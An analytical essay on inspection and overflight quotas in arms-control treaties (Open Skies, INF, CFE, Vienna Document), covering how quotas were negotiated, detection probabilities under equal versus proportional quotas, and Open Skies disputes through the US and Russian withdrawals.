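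The United States first planned the revived Open Skies as an agreement with the Soviet Union alone. *Open Skies*, a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, with persuading President Bush to include the allies on both sides. Bush announced the plan in May 1989 without first telling NATO, and his officials then had to decide how much exposure the United States could accept. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not pose an unacceptable risk to secret programmes and installations.

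Like Khrushchev in the test-ban talks, the Americans were now working out how many visits they could tolerate, but their number was much larger.

In its opening position of December 1989, NATO proposed basing quotas on geographic size (NATO, 1989). Large countries would accept several flights a month, and every country would accept at least one a quarter, though the smallest could share a single quota for their combined territory. Members of the same alliance would not fly over each other. NATO also wanted the two alliances to have roughly equal total quotas, and the Soviet Union's total to roughly equal that of the United States and Canada together.

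Basing quotas on size hardly conflicted with parity in 1989, because the Soviet Union covered about 22 million square kilometres and the United States and Canada together covered nearly 20 million. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time the first members signed the treaty, but the final quotas still match NATO's request exactly. Russia and Belarus together have 42 flights and Ukraine has 12, for the same total of 54 as the United States with 42 and Canada with 12.

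This could be a coincidence, but it would explain why Canada, which has more land than the United States, got the same quota as Ukraine. The treaty did not keep parity between the alliances. NATO's members accept 147 flights in all and the former members of the Warsaw Pact accept 78, but the Pact had dissolved by 1992 and could not object.

Forty-two flights a year fits both the early American and NATO positions, since it is less than one flight a week and comes to three and a half a month. Forty or 45 would also fit, so the exact number was probably settled by bargaining.

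NATO had planned for the two alliances to observe each other, but France objected from the start. It wanted each state to take part in its own right, and pointed out that some members of the Warsaw Pact might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. The first two conferences showed that France was right. In Ottawa in February 1990, the Soviet delegation stopped speaking for its allies, and the parties disagreed on every major issue. In Budapest that spring, it became clear that every other country mainly wanted to fly over the Soviet Union. The two sides moved somewhat closer on quotas there but did not settle them.

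Soviet negotiators also wanted to keep part of their territory closed. By late 1990, when the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, it had moved some 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where that treaty's inspectors could not go. Most European states had no satellites to watch this equipment, so they now had a strong reason to want flights over Soviet Asia.

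UNIDIR reports that Soviet strategists considered flights over the United States very important, and that the opening of the Soviet Far East was balanced against the opening of the United States and Canada. Soviet negotiators also asked for flights over American bases in other countries, such as the Philippines, but dropped this request late in the talks.

In April 1991 a Canadian official took a new NATO offer to Moscow, according to Thomson's *The Treaty on Open Skies*, a briefing published by the Los Alamos National Laboratory. NATO would now share the images with all members, use only sensors that every member could buy, and let the host supply the aircraft. In return, the Soviet Union would have to open all its airspace, accept sensors good enough for military use, and pay the costs if it insisted on its own aircraft. A failed coup that August changed the Soviet leadership's position,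 and its negotiators agreed when formal talks resumed in November. The Soviet Union dissolved the following month, and Russia took its seat.

### Eight flights against four

Equal quotas did not lead to equal numbers of flights. Until the end of the third year after the treaty took effect, no country had to accept more than 75 per cent of its full quota. For both the United States and the Russian-Belarusian group, that limit was 31 flights. The initial allocation in Annex A assigned 28 flights over Russia and Belarus and four over the United States.

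| Partner | Its flights over Russia and Belarus | Flights by Russia and Belarus over it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| France, Germany, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each |
| Canada, Italy, Norway, Turkey | 2 each | 2 each |
| Benelux, Denmark | 1 each | 2 each |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

Russia and Belarus, which counted as one group, exchanged equal numbers of flights with seven of their partners. The large difference was with the United States, which claimed eight flights over them while they claimed only four in return. This did not break the equality rule, because they were also free to claim eight. Doing so would not have required giving up any of the 22 flights they planned over Canada and Europe, since four more flights would have raised their total from 26 to 30, still well below the limit of 42.

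It seems odd that they did not, if Soviet strategists had been so keen to fly over the United States. Part of the reason may be that Russia had its own satellites. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that only some of the permitted sensors might give Russia new information. Russia may also have been short of money, since its military wanted to keep the cost of the flights down.

The eight American flights exceeded the 50 per cent cap if it applies to a state's total active quota, which Article III defines as the sum of the flights assigned to that state. The United States had nine, including one over Ukraine that it shared with Canada, and half of nine, rounded up, is five. France, Germany and Britain also exceeded the cap on this reading, because each had three of its four flights over Russia and Belarus.

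The American government read the cap differently. It calculated Germany's limit over Russia as six, half of the 12 flights that Germany could make once the full quotas applied. By the same method, the American limit was 21, and eight was well below it. This reading must be closer to what the negotiators intended, since they are unlikely to have written a cap into Article III and then broken it four times in Annex A.

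The United States accepted few flights because few countries asked to fly over it. The Senate committee reports that NATO members had apparently agreed informally not to fly over each other, and none of them requested a flight over an ally. Among the former members of the Warsaw Pact, only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, while the others wanted to observe countries closer to them. Hungary and Romania each received a flight over the other, and Bulgaria received flights over Greece, Italy and Turkey.

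Under the treaty's list, NATO members had to accept 34 flights out of a possible 108, and Spain, Portugal and Iceland had to accept none. By contrast, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Ukraine were all at their 75 per cent ceilings, and Russia and Belarus were three flights below theirs. The two largest members, the United States and Russia with Belarus, each had a quota of 42. For Russia and Belarus, this was close to a real limit on how many flights they received. Most of the United States' quota went unused, though other members could use it later, and it also allowed the United States to request more flights of its own.

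The first distribution shaped later ones. When the full quotas took effect, the members were to increase its numbers proportionally wherever possible, and each year's distribution was the fallback for the next.

### What made one flight like another

An equal number of flights would not have meant much if one side had far better cameras, and NATO's 1989 plan would have allowed that. Each country could have flown its own aircraft with any sensors except equipment for intercepting signals. Each alliance would have decided for itself how to share the results.

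The East European governments objected to the unequal sensors. They could no longer rely on the Soviet Union for equipment and did not want to. Early in the talks they obtained a promise that all members would have access to equally good sensors. Western governments still restricted exports of their most advanced sensors, so the promise also limited which sensors they could use themselves. The treaty allows only sensors that all members can buy commercially, and it limits the ground resolution of each type, which is the smallest distance between two objects at which the sensor can still show them as separate.

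| Sensor | Best permitted ground resolution | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | 30 centimetres | Can distinguish a tank from a truck |
| Video camera | 30 centimetres | Can work from below low cloud |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Detects heat, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 metres | Shows large objects, such as railway cars, at night and through cloud |

NATO's negotiators initially wanted images sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a truck, and the other parties came to accept that aim. A resolution of 30 centimetres is enough for that, but not for studying a particular model of tank. This limit suited Soviet officers, who knew that American satellites took better pictures but did not want every treaty member to have pictures of that quality.

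Each side also had something to protect in the argument over radar. The Soviet Union at first wanted no radar. In April 1990 it accepted radar with a resolution of 10 metres, and in autumn 1991 it moved to 3 metres. The United States did not want a finer resolution either, because it would have had to let other countries buy the technology. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency then had to develop a reliable radar with a resolution no finer than the treaty allowed.

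NATO wanted infrared images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, but the Soviet Union said that such images would help an enemy plan an attack. The two sides settled on 50 centimetres, and visitors could not use infrared during the phase-in period unless the host agreed.

The choice of aircraft was harder to settle. Soviet negotiators had long worried that a visiting aircraft might carry hidden intelligence equipment. At talks on military exercises in the mid-1980s, they had insisted that inspectors use the host's aircraft and crew. Under Open Skies, the visitors normally bring their own aircraft, but the host may require them to use one of the host's instead, which negotiators called the "taxi option".

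A host that uses the taxi option must provide an aircraft that can fly at least half of the planned route without refuelling and carries all four types of sensor at the best permitted quality. The side that doesn't supply the aircraft may inspect its sensors and ask for a demonstration flight. When the visitors fly their own aircraft, the host's monitors travel with them.

The requirements for a taxi aircraft were much weaker during the phase-in period. One panoramic camera or a pair of ordinary ones was enough, and the aircraft did not need any particular range. The Senate committee expected this to matter if Russia used the taxi option. Russia planned to supply An-30 aircraft, whose cameras could not reach the required resolution from high altitude, so they would have to fly low and would photograph less ground. An American flight over Russia could then have shown less than a Russian flight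 over America, although each would have counted as one flight against a quota.

The American government said it did not intend to make visitors use American aircraft, even though doing so would have reduced the risk of hidden equipment. It argued that letting visitors choose would build the most confidence. The committee pointed out that the United States might therefore allow Russian aircraft over its own territory while American crews had to use Russian aircraft over Russia.

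All hosts received the same warning. Visitors had to give 72 hours' notice of their arrival and, after landing, hand over a detailed route at least 24 hours before the flight. The aircraft had to fly directly between the points on the plan and could not circle over a place of interest. The host could propose changes to the route, but not ones that would keep any of its territory out of view. No country had to receive two visiting teams at once. A day is enough time to move something indoors, and the Pentagon set up a system to alert American bases and defence companies that a flight might pass over them.

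NATO originally wanted to keep the images within each alliance because the Warsaw Pact could learn from them exactly what Western crews could see, and so hide Soviet forces better. This argument became weaker once the treaty defined every sensor precisely, because a government could then calculate how visible its forces were without seeing the images. The East European states also had no alliance left to share images with, and they were especially interested in pictures of Russia.

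The final treaty therefore let every member buy the images from any flight. In the first distribution, Benelux had one flight over Russia and Belarus, but it could buy the images from the other 27 flights there. Hungary had no flights over the United States, but it could buy the images from all four of Russia's flights there. A larger quota let a country choose more of the routes and dates but did not give it exclusive use of the images.

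## How much does an equal quota reveal about each side, and what would a proportional one change?

The INF Treaty had only two parties, so neither could draw on other members' inspections as Open Skies members could. Each relied on its own inspectors, satellites and other intelligence. Each could make 20 surprise visits a year, which could cover a much larger share of the 31 American sites than of the 130 Soviet ones.

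### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose that a country has declared *N* sites and is breaking the treaty at *k* of them, for instance by hiding a missile there. Inspectors visit *m* different sites, which they choose at random. The chance that they visit at least one site in violation is

$$P=1-\binom{N-k}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}$$

$\binom{N}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose *m* sites out of *N*, and $\binom{N-k}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose *m* clean sites. The fraction is the chance that the inspectors see only clean sites. With five sites, for example, there are ten ways to choose two. If one of the five is in violation, six of the ten pairs are clean, so the inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of finding it.

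For a single violation, the formula reduces to the coverage, *m*/*N*. Twenty American inspections had a 15 per cent chance of finding one violation among the 130 Soviet sites, while twenty Soviet inspections had a 65 per cent chance among the 31 American ones. With three violations, the chances rose to 40 and 96 per cent. The Americans would have needed 84 inspections a year, or more than three every two weeks, to have a 65 per cent chance of finding a single Soviet violation.

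The gap narrows over time, because inspectors have several rounds of visits in which to find a missile hidden for several years. In the first three years, American teams could have visited 60 different Soviet sites, giving them a 46 per cent chance of reaching a single violation and an 85 per cent chance of reaching at least one of three. Soviet teams could have visited every American site before the end of the second year. But if inspectors never returned to a site, the host would know it was safe to use after their visit, so inspectors would have had to repeat some visits and accept slightly lower chances.

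Random visits are much better at finding widespread cheating than a single case. Twenty visits to the Soviet sites would have had an 82 per cent chance of reaching at least one of ten violations. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same formula to spot checks on private data, such as the secret questions in an AI test. If each item has a one in ten chance of selection, the check will miss a lone bad item nine times in ten but will almost certainly include at least one of fifty.

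Inspections can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is low. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, studies how to check thousands of satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. Huber calculates that if inspectors examine a tenth of the satellites, recognise nine warheads out of ten, and find nothing, they can be only 43 per cent confident that there are no more than five warheads. But a government that had hidden five would have faced a 37 per cent risk of discovery, which Huber thinks may be enough to deter it. An inspecting government that wants proof of compliance will therefore ask for more visits than one that only wants to deter cheating.

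### When inspectors miss things or have a tip

The INF figures assume that inspectors always recognise a violation at the site they visit. If they recognise it with probability κ and visit a fraction *f* of the sites, Huber gives the chance of finding at least one of *k* violations as roughly

$$1-(1-\kappa f)^k$$

when *f* is small. The exact calculation for three violations and inspectors who recognise nine out of ten gives 36 per cent for the Soviet sites and 93 per cent for the American ones, so little changes. If the inspectors recognise only half, the chances fall to 21 and 69 per cent. A host that manages to clear half of its guilty sites before the inspectors arrive does the same damage, which is why it mattered that INF hosts had only an hour before they had to stop removing things.

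The formula also covers only declared sites. If the missile is in an unlisted warehouse, the chance of finding it is zero, whatever the quota. Karamuk and colleagues note that data sampling has the same limit, because a sample can show the quality of the items on a list but not that the list is complete.

Real inspectors rarely choose at random, because they usually know something about the sites. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) models this by giving each item its own probability of inspection, which can depend on what the inspector knows about it. Suppose that satellite pictures make 26 of the 130 Soviet sites look suspicious, and that there is an 80 per cent chance that a single violation is at one of them. Inspectors who spend all 20 visits on these sites have a 62 per cent chance of reaching it, almost as high as the chance Soviet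 inspectors have in America without any such information.

The host may learn what arouses suspicion and move the missile to one of the other 104 sites, which inspectors have no reason to visit. Inspectors can guard against this by reserving some visits for those sites. With five reserved, their chance of finding the missile is 47 per cent if the tip is still correct and 5 per cent if the host has moved the missile. Good intelligence can make up for much of the disadvantage of having many sites to inspect, but it helps least against a host that knows how it is being watched.

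### The same 40 visits, divided differently

The two sides together had 40 surprise inspections a year and 161 sites. Dividing the inspections in proportion to the number of sites each side had to inspect would have given the Americans 32 and the Soviets 8, enough for each to cover about 25 per cent of the other's sites a year. Dividing them by missiles would have given the Americans 27 and the Soviets 13, because the Soviet Union declared twice as many missiles as the United States.

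In each pair in the table, the first figure is the American chance of finding a violation at a Soviet site, and the second is the Soviet chance of finding one at an American site. All figures are percentages for one year of random visits.

| How the 40 visits are divided | One violation | Three violations | Violations at a tenth of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally: 20 and 20 | 15 and 65 | 40 and 96 | 90 and 96 |
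| By missiles: 27 and 13 | 21 and 42 | 51 and 82 | 96 and 82 |
| By sites: 32 and 8 | 25 and 26 | 57 and 61 | 98 and 61 |

If both sides are hiding the same number of violations, dividing the visits in proportion to each side's number of sites gives both nearly the same chance of finding one. But the last column assumes that each side cheats at a tenth of its sites, which means 13 Soviet sites and three American ones. In that case the equal quota comes closer to giving both sides the same chance, while the proportional one makes the Soviet Union, which has more sites, far more likely to be caught. For the same reason, a pollster can use a sample of about the same size for a small country as for a large one.

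The choice between equal and proportional quotas depends partly on what an inspecting government wants to learn. If it fears a certain number of hidden missiles, it should want a proportional quota, because thirty missiles aimed at Europe are equally dangerous whether their owner has 31 bases or 130. If it wants to know whether the other side generally follows the rules at its bases, an equal quota gives both sides about the same amount of information. The INF Treaty banned a weapon outright, so detecting hidden missiles seems closer to its purpose.

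### A percentage of declared units

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, used a proportional rule. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its inspectors counted "objects of verification" rather than bases. These were mostly regiments, brigades and air wings that held such weapons, along with storage sites, repair units and training schools. Several objects could share one base, and each needed its own inspection.

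The *Protocol on Inspection*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces online, sets each state's passive quota as a percentage of these declared units. The table applies the percentages to the numbers that three states declared in February 1991, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists them. The American figure covers only forces stationed in Europe.

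| Phase | Units open to inspection | Soviet Union (910 units) | Germany (470 units) | United States (169 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 182 | 94 | 34 |
| Three years of reductions | 10% a year | 91 a year | 47 a year | 17 a year |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 182 | 94 | 34 |
| Every year afterwards | 15% a year | 137 a year | 71 a year | 25 a year |

The later rows assume a constant number of units, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the treaty took effect in July 1992, and its successor states had divided most of its units among themselves.

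The percentages varied with the work inspectors had to do, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, which sets out the American government's reading of the rules. They were highest when inspectors were checking the original lists and, later, whether each state had come down to its limits. They were lowest during the three years of reductions, when inspectors could also watch, without any quota, as weapons were destroyed.

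A proportional rule of this kind works roughly as the formula predicts. In the first 120 days, random inspections would have had a 49 per cent chance of reaching at least one of three violations among the Soviet units. The chance would have been the same for three violations among the American units, although there were five times as many Soviet units. Very small forces were an exception, because every state with any units had to accept at least one inspection a year. Luxembourg had two units, so one inspection covered half of its declared forces.

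The treaty also allowed *challenge inspections* of any area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. These could take up to 15 per cent of the declared-site quota, or 23 per cent in the final phase. The host could refuse, but a refused request did not count against the quota. Of the 44 inspections that American teams carried out in the first 120 days, only one was a challenge inspection, in Belarus, according to a history of the American inspections hosted by FAS.

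### The argument over what to count

The negotiators could agree on proportional quotas and still disagree about what to base them on, a question that SIPRI describes as one of the main disputes over verification. NATO wanted a formula that combined a country's area with the number of weapons there. The Warsaw Pact preferred to count military units, storage sites and training camps.

Each formula suited the side that proposed it. By independent estimates, NATO's formula would have led to about 350 inspections a year in NATO countries and 800 in the Warsaw Pact. Pact negotiators complained that it would give the West 900 days of inspection a year and the East only 400. NATO replied that basing quotas on the number of sites would distort them, since some states spread their weapons thinly across many sites while others kept large arsenals at a few. The INF lists had the same problem, because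 the average American site held twice as many missiles as the average Soviet one.

The final rule counted units, as the Pact had wanted. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, had said that inspecting 7 or 8 per cent of them would be enough, though he offered up to 15 per cent in some phases to meet NATO's concerns. The treaty set somewhat higher percentages than he had offered.

Calculation alone could not have settled the matter, because two governments could use the same formula correctly after making different decisions about what to put into it. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (Strait and Sicherman, 2008), an American laboratory study that dates from the negotiations although it is catalogued under 2008, lists the decisions that governments had to make first. They had to choose how likely inspectors should be to detect a violation and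 how much risk of a false accusation to accept. They also had to decide how large a violation would matter militarily, how much intrusion extra inspections were worth, and how far to rely on inspections by allies.

NATO then had to divide the right to inspect among its members. FAS's history says that the alliance started from the share of inspections that each member had to receive. By that measure the United States would have had 8 per cent, or about 20, of the 251 inspections that NATO planned in the East during the first 120 days, but it got 45. American officials argued that the number of their units in Europe understated their contribution to the alliance, and that they had the money and experience to carry out more inspections. Several small members gave up some of their inspections in return for places on American teams. So even when the size of a state's forces determines how many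 inspections it must accept, other factors can determine how many it may conduct.

### Three inspections for everyone

The Vienna Document uses both kinds of quota. It is a politically binding agreement on military openness among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The 1999 edition, in the text published by CVCE (2005), a research centre in Luxembourg, provides for two kinds of visit:

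- *Inspections* look for large exercises or troop movements that a state should have announced. The visiting state chooses an area, and up to four inspectors can spend 48 hours there. No state has to accept more than three a year, or more than one from the same state.
- *Evaluation visits* check the information that a state has reported about its forces. A team of up to three spends at most 12 hours with one unit. A state has to accept one visit a year for every 60 units it has reported, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15.

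The flat number makes sense for inspections because inspectors are interested in what is happening in an area, not in a list of units. But it gives very unequal coverage. Three visits are a lot for Luxembourg and very few for Russia, even counting only its European part.

Evaluation visits increase with the size of a state's forces, but not enough to keep coverage constant. A state with 20 units has to accept one visit, which covers 5 per cent of them. A state with 600 has to accept ten, or 1.7 per cent, and one with 1,800 has to accept the maximum of 15, or 0.8 per cent. Coverage is higher in small states because the quota is rounded up, and lower in large ones because it is capped. Even the mid-range figure of 1.7 per cent is only about a ninth of the 15 per cent that the CFE Treaty allowed in its final phase.

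### When the year's quota runs out

When many members share a quota, those that inspect early in the year can use it up. On 19 March 2014, a day after Russia annexed Crimea, Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre, announced that a coming Ukrainian inspection would be the last in Russia that year under the Vienna Document. Other members had used up the rest of the quota, according to Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014). For more than nine months, as the crisis in Ukraine turned into a war, no member could demand another inspection on Russian territory under that quota.

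Spreading inspections over the year would have helped. The 1999 text limits evaluation visits to two a month, so the quota of a state with the maximum of 15 cannot run out before August. It sets no monthly limit on inspections, so all three can take place in January.

A state's own partners can use up its quota too. The Vienna Document's limit of three inspections covers friendly and suspicious inspectors alike. The CFE Treaty allowed a state to inspect another member of its own alliance up to five times a year, and these visits counted against the host's quota. SIPRI calculates that the six members of the Warsaw Pact could in theory have inspected one another 150 times a year.

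The real maximum was lower, because some countries did not have to accept that many visits. During the reduction phase, allies could have filled Hungary's whole quota of about six inspections a year, as well as the quotas of Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. In the Soviet Union, they could have used at most 25 of the 91 inspections, so the total comes to about 85. SIPRI adds that members were not allowed to inspect one another simply to keep the other alliance out, but a government that did so could always claim another reason. It is unclear whether any government inspected an ally for this purpose.

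Open Skies members avoided a rush for places by planning ahead. From 2006 they also used their yearly talks on dividing up the flights to make a first attempt at spreading them over the year, according to a paper for the treaty's 2010 review conference (OSCE, 2010). A rush is less of a problem in a treaty between two parties, since nobody else can use up the quota, but a party that makes all its visits early in the year has none left if a crisis comes later.

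### Equal numbers or equal assurance

An equal quota is much easier to negotiate than a proportional one, because the parties only have to agree on one number and don't have to decide whether to count bases, regiments or missiles. It also treats them as equals, and neither has to receive more foreign teams than the other. Governments care about equal treatment. The United States opened a factory in Utah to Soviet inspectors largely so that each side would have a factory under inspection.

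An equal quota can still expose individual sites unequally. Twenty visits a year gave an American site a 65 per cent chance of a visit and a Soviet site only 15 per cent. The total number of visits may matter most to officials worried about what foreign officers might learn, while the chance of a visit matters more to a base commander with something to protect.

Proportional quotas bring the two sides' assurance closer together, but they reduce the larger party's. If INF inspections had been allocated in proportion to each side's sites, the Soviet Union would have received four for every one it made. Its chance of finding at least one of three American violations would have fallen from 96 to 61 per cent, while the American chance of doing the same in the Soviet Union would have risen only from 40 to 57. The Soviet Union would have lost about twice as much assurance as the United States gained,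 and would also have received more inspectors. Keeping the Soviet quota at 20 and raising the American one to 84 would have avoided this loss, but the Soviet Union would have had to receive a foreign team about every four days.

Each rule also gives the parties a reason to adjust their lists. Under a proportional quota, a party that declares less receives fewer visits. Under the CFE Treaty, a party could declare fewer units without lying, because a government could choose to count battalions within 15 kilometres of each other or of their brigade's headquarters as part of the brigade. The Soviet Union went much further before the treaty was signed and moved equipment east of the Urals. Much of this equipment came from support units, which no longer counted because they were left with no weapons that the treaty limited. According to FAS's history, the number of Soviet units open to inspection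 fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

At 20 per cent, that reduced the first round of inspections from about 300 to fewer than 200. Soviet leaders probably cared more about saving the equipment from destruction, but they got the smaller quota as well.

Under an equal quota, a party instead has a reason to pad its list, because each extra site lowers the chance that inspectors visit any given one. If the Soviet Union had added 130 empty bases to its INF list, the chance of reaching a single violation in a year would have fallen from 15 to 8 per cent. Under a proportional quota, the empty bases would have brought additional inspections. Padding a list is probably harder to get away with than shortening it, at least if inspectors visit every listed site once at the start, as they did under the INF Treaty. They can see that a listed base is empty, but they have no right to visit one that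 is missing from the list.

The CFE Treaty's proportional rule may have been acceptable partly because the two alliances were fairly close in size by the measure they chose. NATO had declared 1,899 units and the former members of the Warsaw Pact 1,507, so in the first round NATO could receive about 380 inspections and the former Pact members about 300. Pact negotiators had resisted a formula that would have subjected them to more than twice as many inspections as NATO. A proportional rule based on the INF Treaty's sites would have produced a ratio of four to one.

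## What happened when a party thought the exchange had become uneven?

An exchange with equal quotas could still become uneven if a party left its own visits unused, restricted the ones it received, or withdrew while its allies kept inspecting. The record is fullest for Open Skies, because its members flew over each other's territory for almost two decades before the United States and Russia left.

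### Nearly three flights to one

The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to State Department figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Code and Dagger's *How the US Says Russia Is Cheating in the 'Open Skies'* gives the department's count up to mid-July 2017, and the Heritage Foundation (2020) gives its count for 2019. The table's first row shows what the members agreed in 1992 for the treaty's opening phase.

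| Period | American flights over Russia | Russian flights over the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution (planned) | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2002 to mid-July 2017 | 184 | 66 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |

Russia could have claimed as many flights over the United States as it received from there, so the quotas did not cause this difference. Russia mostly flew elsewhere. Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, two researchers in Hamburg, obtained data on every flight from 2002 to 2019. *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, which NukeWatch reprinted from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports their finding that more than 87 per cent of the flights by Russia and Belarus went over Europe and Canada.

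Their figure allows a rough estimate of Russia's whole exchange with the other members. If the 66 flights over the United States were less than 13 per cent of all flights by Russia and Belarus, the two countries had made more than 500 flights by mid-2017. Other members had made about 450 flights over Russia and Belarus, since almost a third of all flights were over those two countries. Russia was therefore far behind in its exchange with the United States but about level with the membership as a whole.

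NATO members did not fly over each other, so most of their flights went east, and many were joint. Graef (2020) reports in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* that American aircraft made 112 flights up to 2019 and that European or Canadian crews shared 57 of them. Americans also joined 89 flights on European aircraft over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. By these figures, nearly three quarters of the roughly 200 flights Americans took part in were joint. According to the Arms Control Association, a joint flight counted against the active quota of every state that took part, but only once against the host's passive quota.

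Of the roughly 500 Open Skies flights over Russia and Belarus by 2019, about 300 had no American participants, but the United States could buy the images from those too. Kütt concluded that the United States benefited most from the treaty, because it could fly over Russia and received few flights in return.

### Limits and counter-limits

Open Skies members argued over access from the start, but they settled some of the disputes. Russia restricted flights over Chechnya in 2002, and the United States did not open all of its islands. Both disputes ended in 2016, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia.

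A dispute over Russia's border with Georgia was harder to settle. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border. In 2010 Russia applied this rule to its borders with the two regions and closed a strip along them to visiting aircraft. No other member accepted the argument, because they all regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a member. In 2012 Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights and gave up its own flights over Russia. In 2018 Russia offered to reopen the strip if Georgia admitted its flights again, but the two governments never reached an agreement.

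The next dispute was over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish flight zigzagged over it, and Russia said this had disrupted the local airport and endangered civil aviation. In June Russia limited flights over the territory to 500 kilometres. It argued that visitors could still make as many flights as before and observe Kaliningrad efficiently. The other members replied that the treaty allowed no such limit and that the restriction reduced coverage of an important military area.

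*An Open Question* (Frank, 2020) notes that the 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad prevented any single flight from observing the whole territory, where Russia had been refurbishing missile bases. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometres, so the limit allowed 33 kilometres of flight per 1,000 square kilometres, twice the average that a full year of flights could provide over Russia and Belarus. But that average includes Siberian forest, which makes it a poor standard for a territory full of military bases.

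The United States answered with limits of its own in 2017. It restricted Russian flights over Hawaii, home of its Pacific Fleet, to 900 kilometres and stopped Russian crews from using two air bases in the American states of Georgia and South Dakota. Davis recounts in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia then reduced the number of its airfields open to American aircraft. These restrictions left the quotas unchanged but made each flight less useful. A flight over Kaliningrad counted as one flight whether it was 500 kilometres long or much longer.

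Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre, listed further complaints at a members' conference in July 2020. He said that the United States had refused to admit Russia's An-30B aircraft in 2015, that Britain and France kept their overseas territories closed, and that Britain, Norway and Canada set minimum altitudes that prevented Russia from using its basic set of sensors. Graef finds the An-30B complaint surprising, because Russia had never used the aircraft over North America due to its short range. Russia planned to do so in 2015 only because its usual long-range aircraft was under repair.

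### A year without flights

In October 2017 the members met to divide up the flights for 2018. Russia had asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia refused to accept any distribution that included it, according to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin. The members approved each year's distribution as a package by consensus, so Georgia's refusal blocked all of it. They made no ordinary quota flights in 2018, not even between countries that had no dispute with each other.

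The treaty's fallback was to use the previous year's quota distribution, but the quota flights stopped anyway. Two members could still arrange a flight outside the quotas, and the United States made one over Ukraine late in the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*.

The United States and Russia were also arguing about cameras that year. Russia had replaced the film cameras on its aircraft with digital ones, and the United States refused to certify them until the autumn. Some American officials feared that the digital cameras would make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. Others answered that the treaty's limit on resolution applied to digital cameras as well as film, and that commercial satellites took sharper pictures. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, host countries could also inspect the software that turned the data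 into images.

The Congressional Research Service says the camera dispute delayed flights in 2018. The quarrel with Georgia must have mattered more, because it left every member without a quota, even for flights that involved no Russian aircraft. The members agreed on a slightly different distribution of quotas on 22 October 2018, and flights resumed in 2019.

### Why Washington left

The United States announced on 21 May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 22 November. The US government blamed Russian violations, above all the limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. It also objected that Russia had refused an American-Canadian flight over a military exercise in 2019. Russia replied that the flight would have been unsafe and that the United States had rejected another date.

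Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added that Russia was using the images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. According to Frank, American officials acknowledged that the treaty allowed members to photograph infrastructure, and they gave no examples of such targeting.

Some American politicians also thought the exchange unfair, although the United States made far more flights than it received. Republican senators such as Tom Cotton and Ted Cruz argued that satellites made the treaty almost useless to the United States, which gave away more than it gained. Their argument depends on how much each side learns from a flight. If American satellites already show everything an aircraft can, the eighteenth flight over Russia adds very little, while eight Russian flights over America might still reveal something. The flights also cost money, and the Air Force wanted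 about $250 million for two new aircraft and better sensors.

But the American military acted as if the flights were useful. It planned 21 for 2020, which would have been its busiest year. The images were also more valuable to America's allies, most of which had no satellites of their own.

The State Department publicly reported serious concerns about Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty from 2005 to 2017 but did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. In May 2020, twelve European governments said that they shared the American concerns and would go on applying the treaty. According to Davis, none of the remaining members thought the Russian restrictions serious enough to endanger it. Russia had relaxed one of them that February, letting an American, Estonian and Lithuanian crew fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Its reasons are unclear, but it may have been trying to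 influence the debate in Washington.

### Why Russia asked for promises about the images

After the United States withdrew, its NATO allies could still fly over Russia, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. The treaty restricted the images to its members, but Moscow expected the allies to pass them on to Washington. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, had already written in the spring of 2020 that Russia "would be discriminated against" because the Americans would get the images and be free of Russian flights.

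In November 2020 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked the remaining Open Skies members for two written, legally binding promises. The first was not to give the United States data from flights over Russia. The second was not to close any part of their territory to Russian flights because American bases were there. Without the second promise, Russia could have lost the ability to observe American forces in Europe as well as in America.

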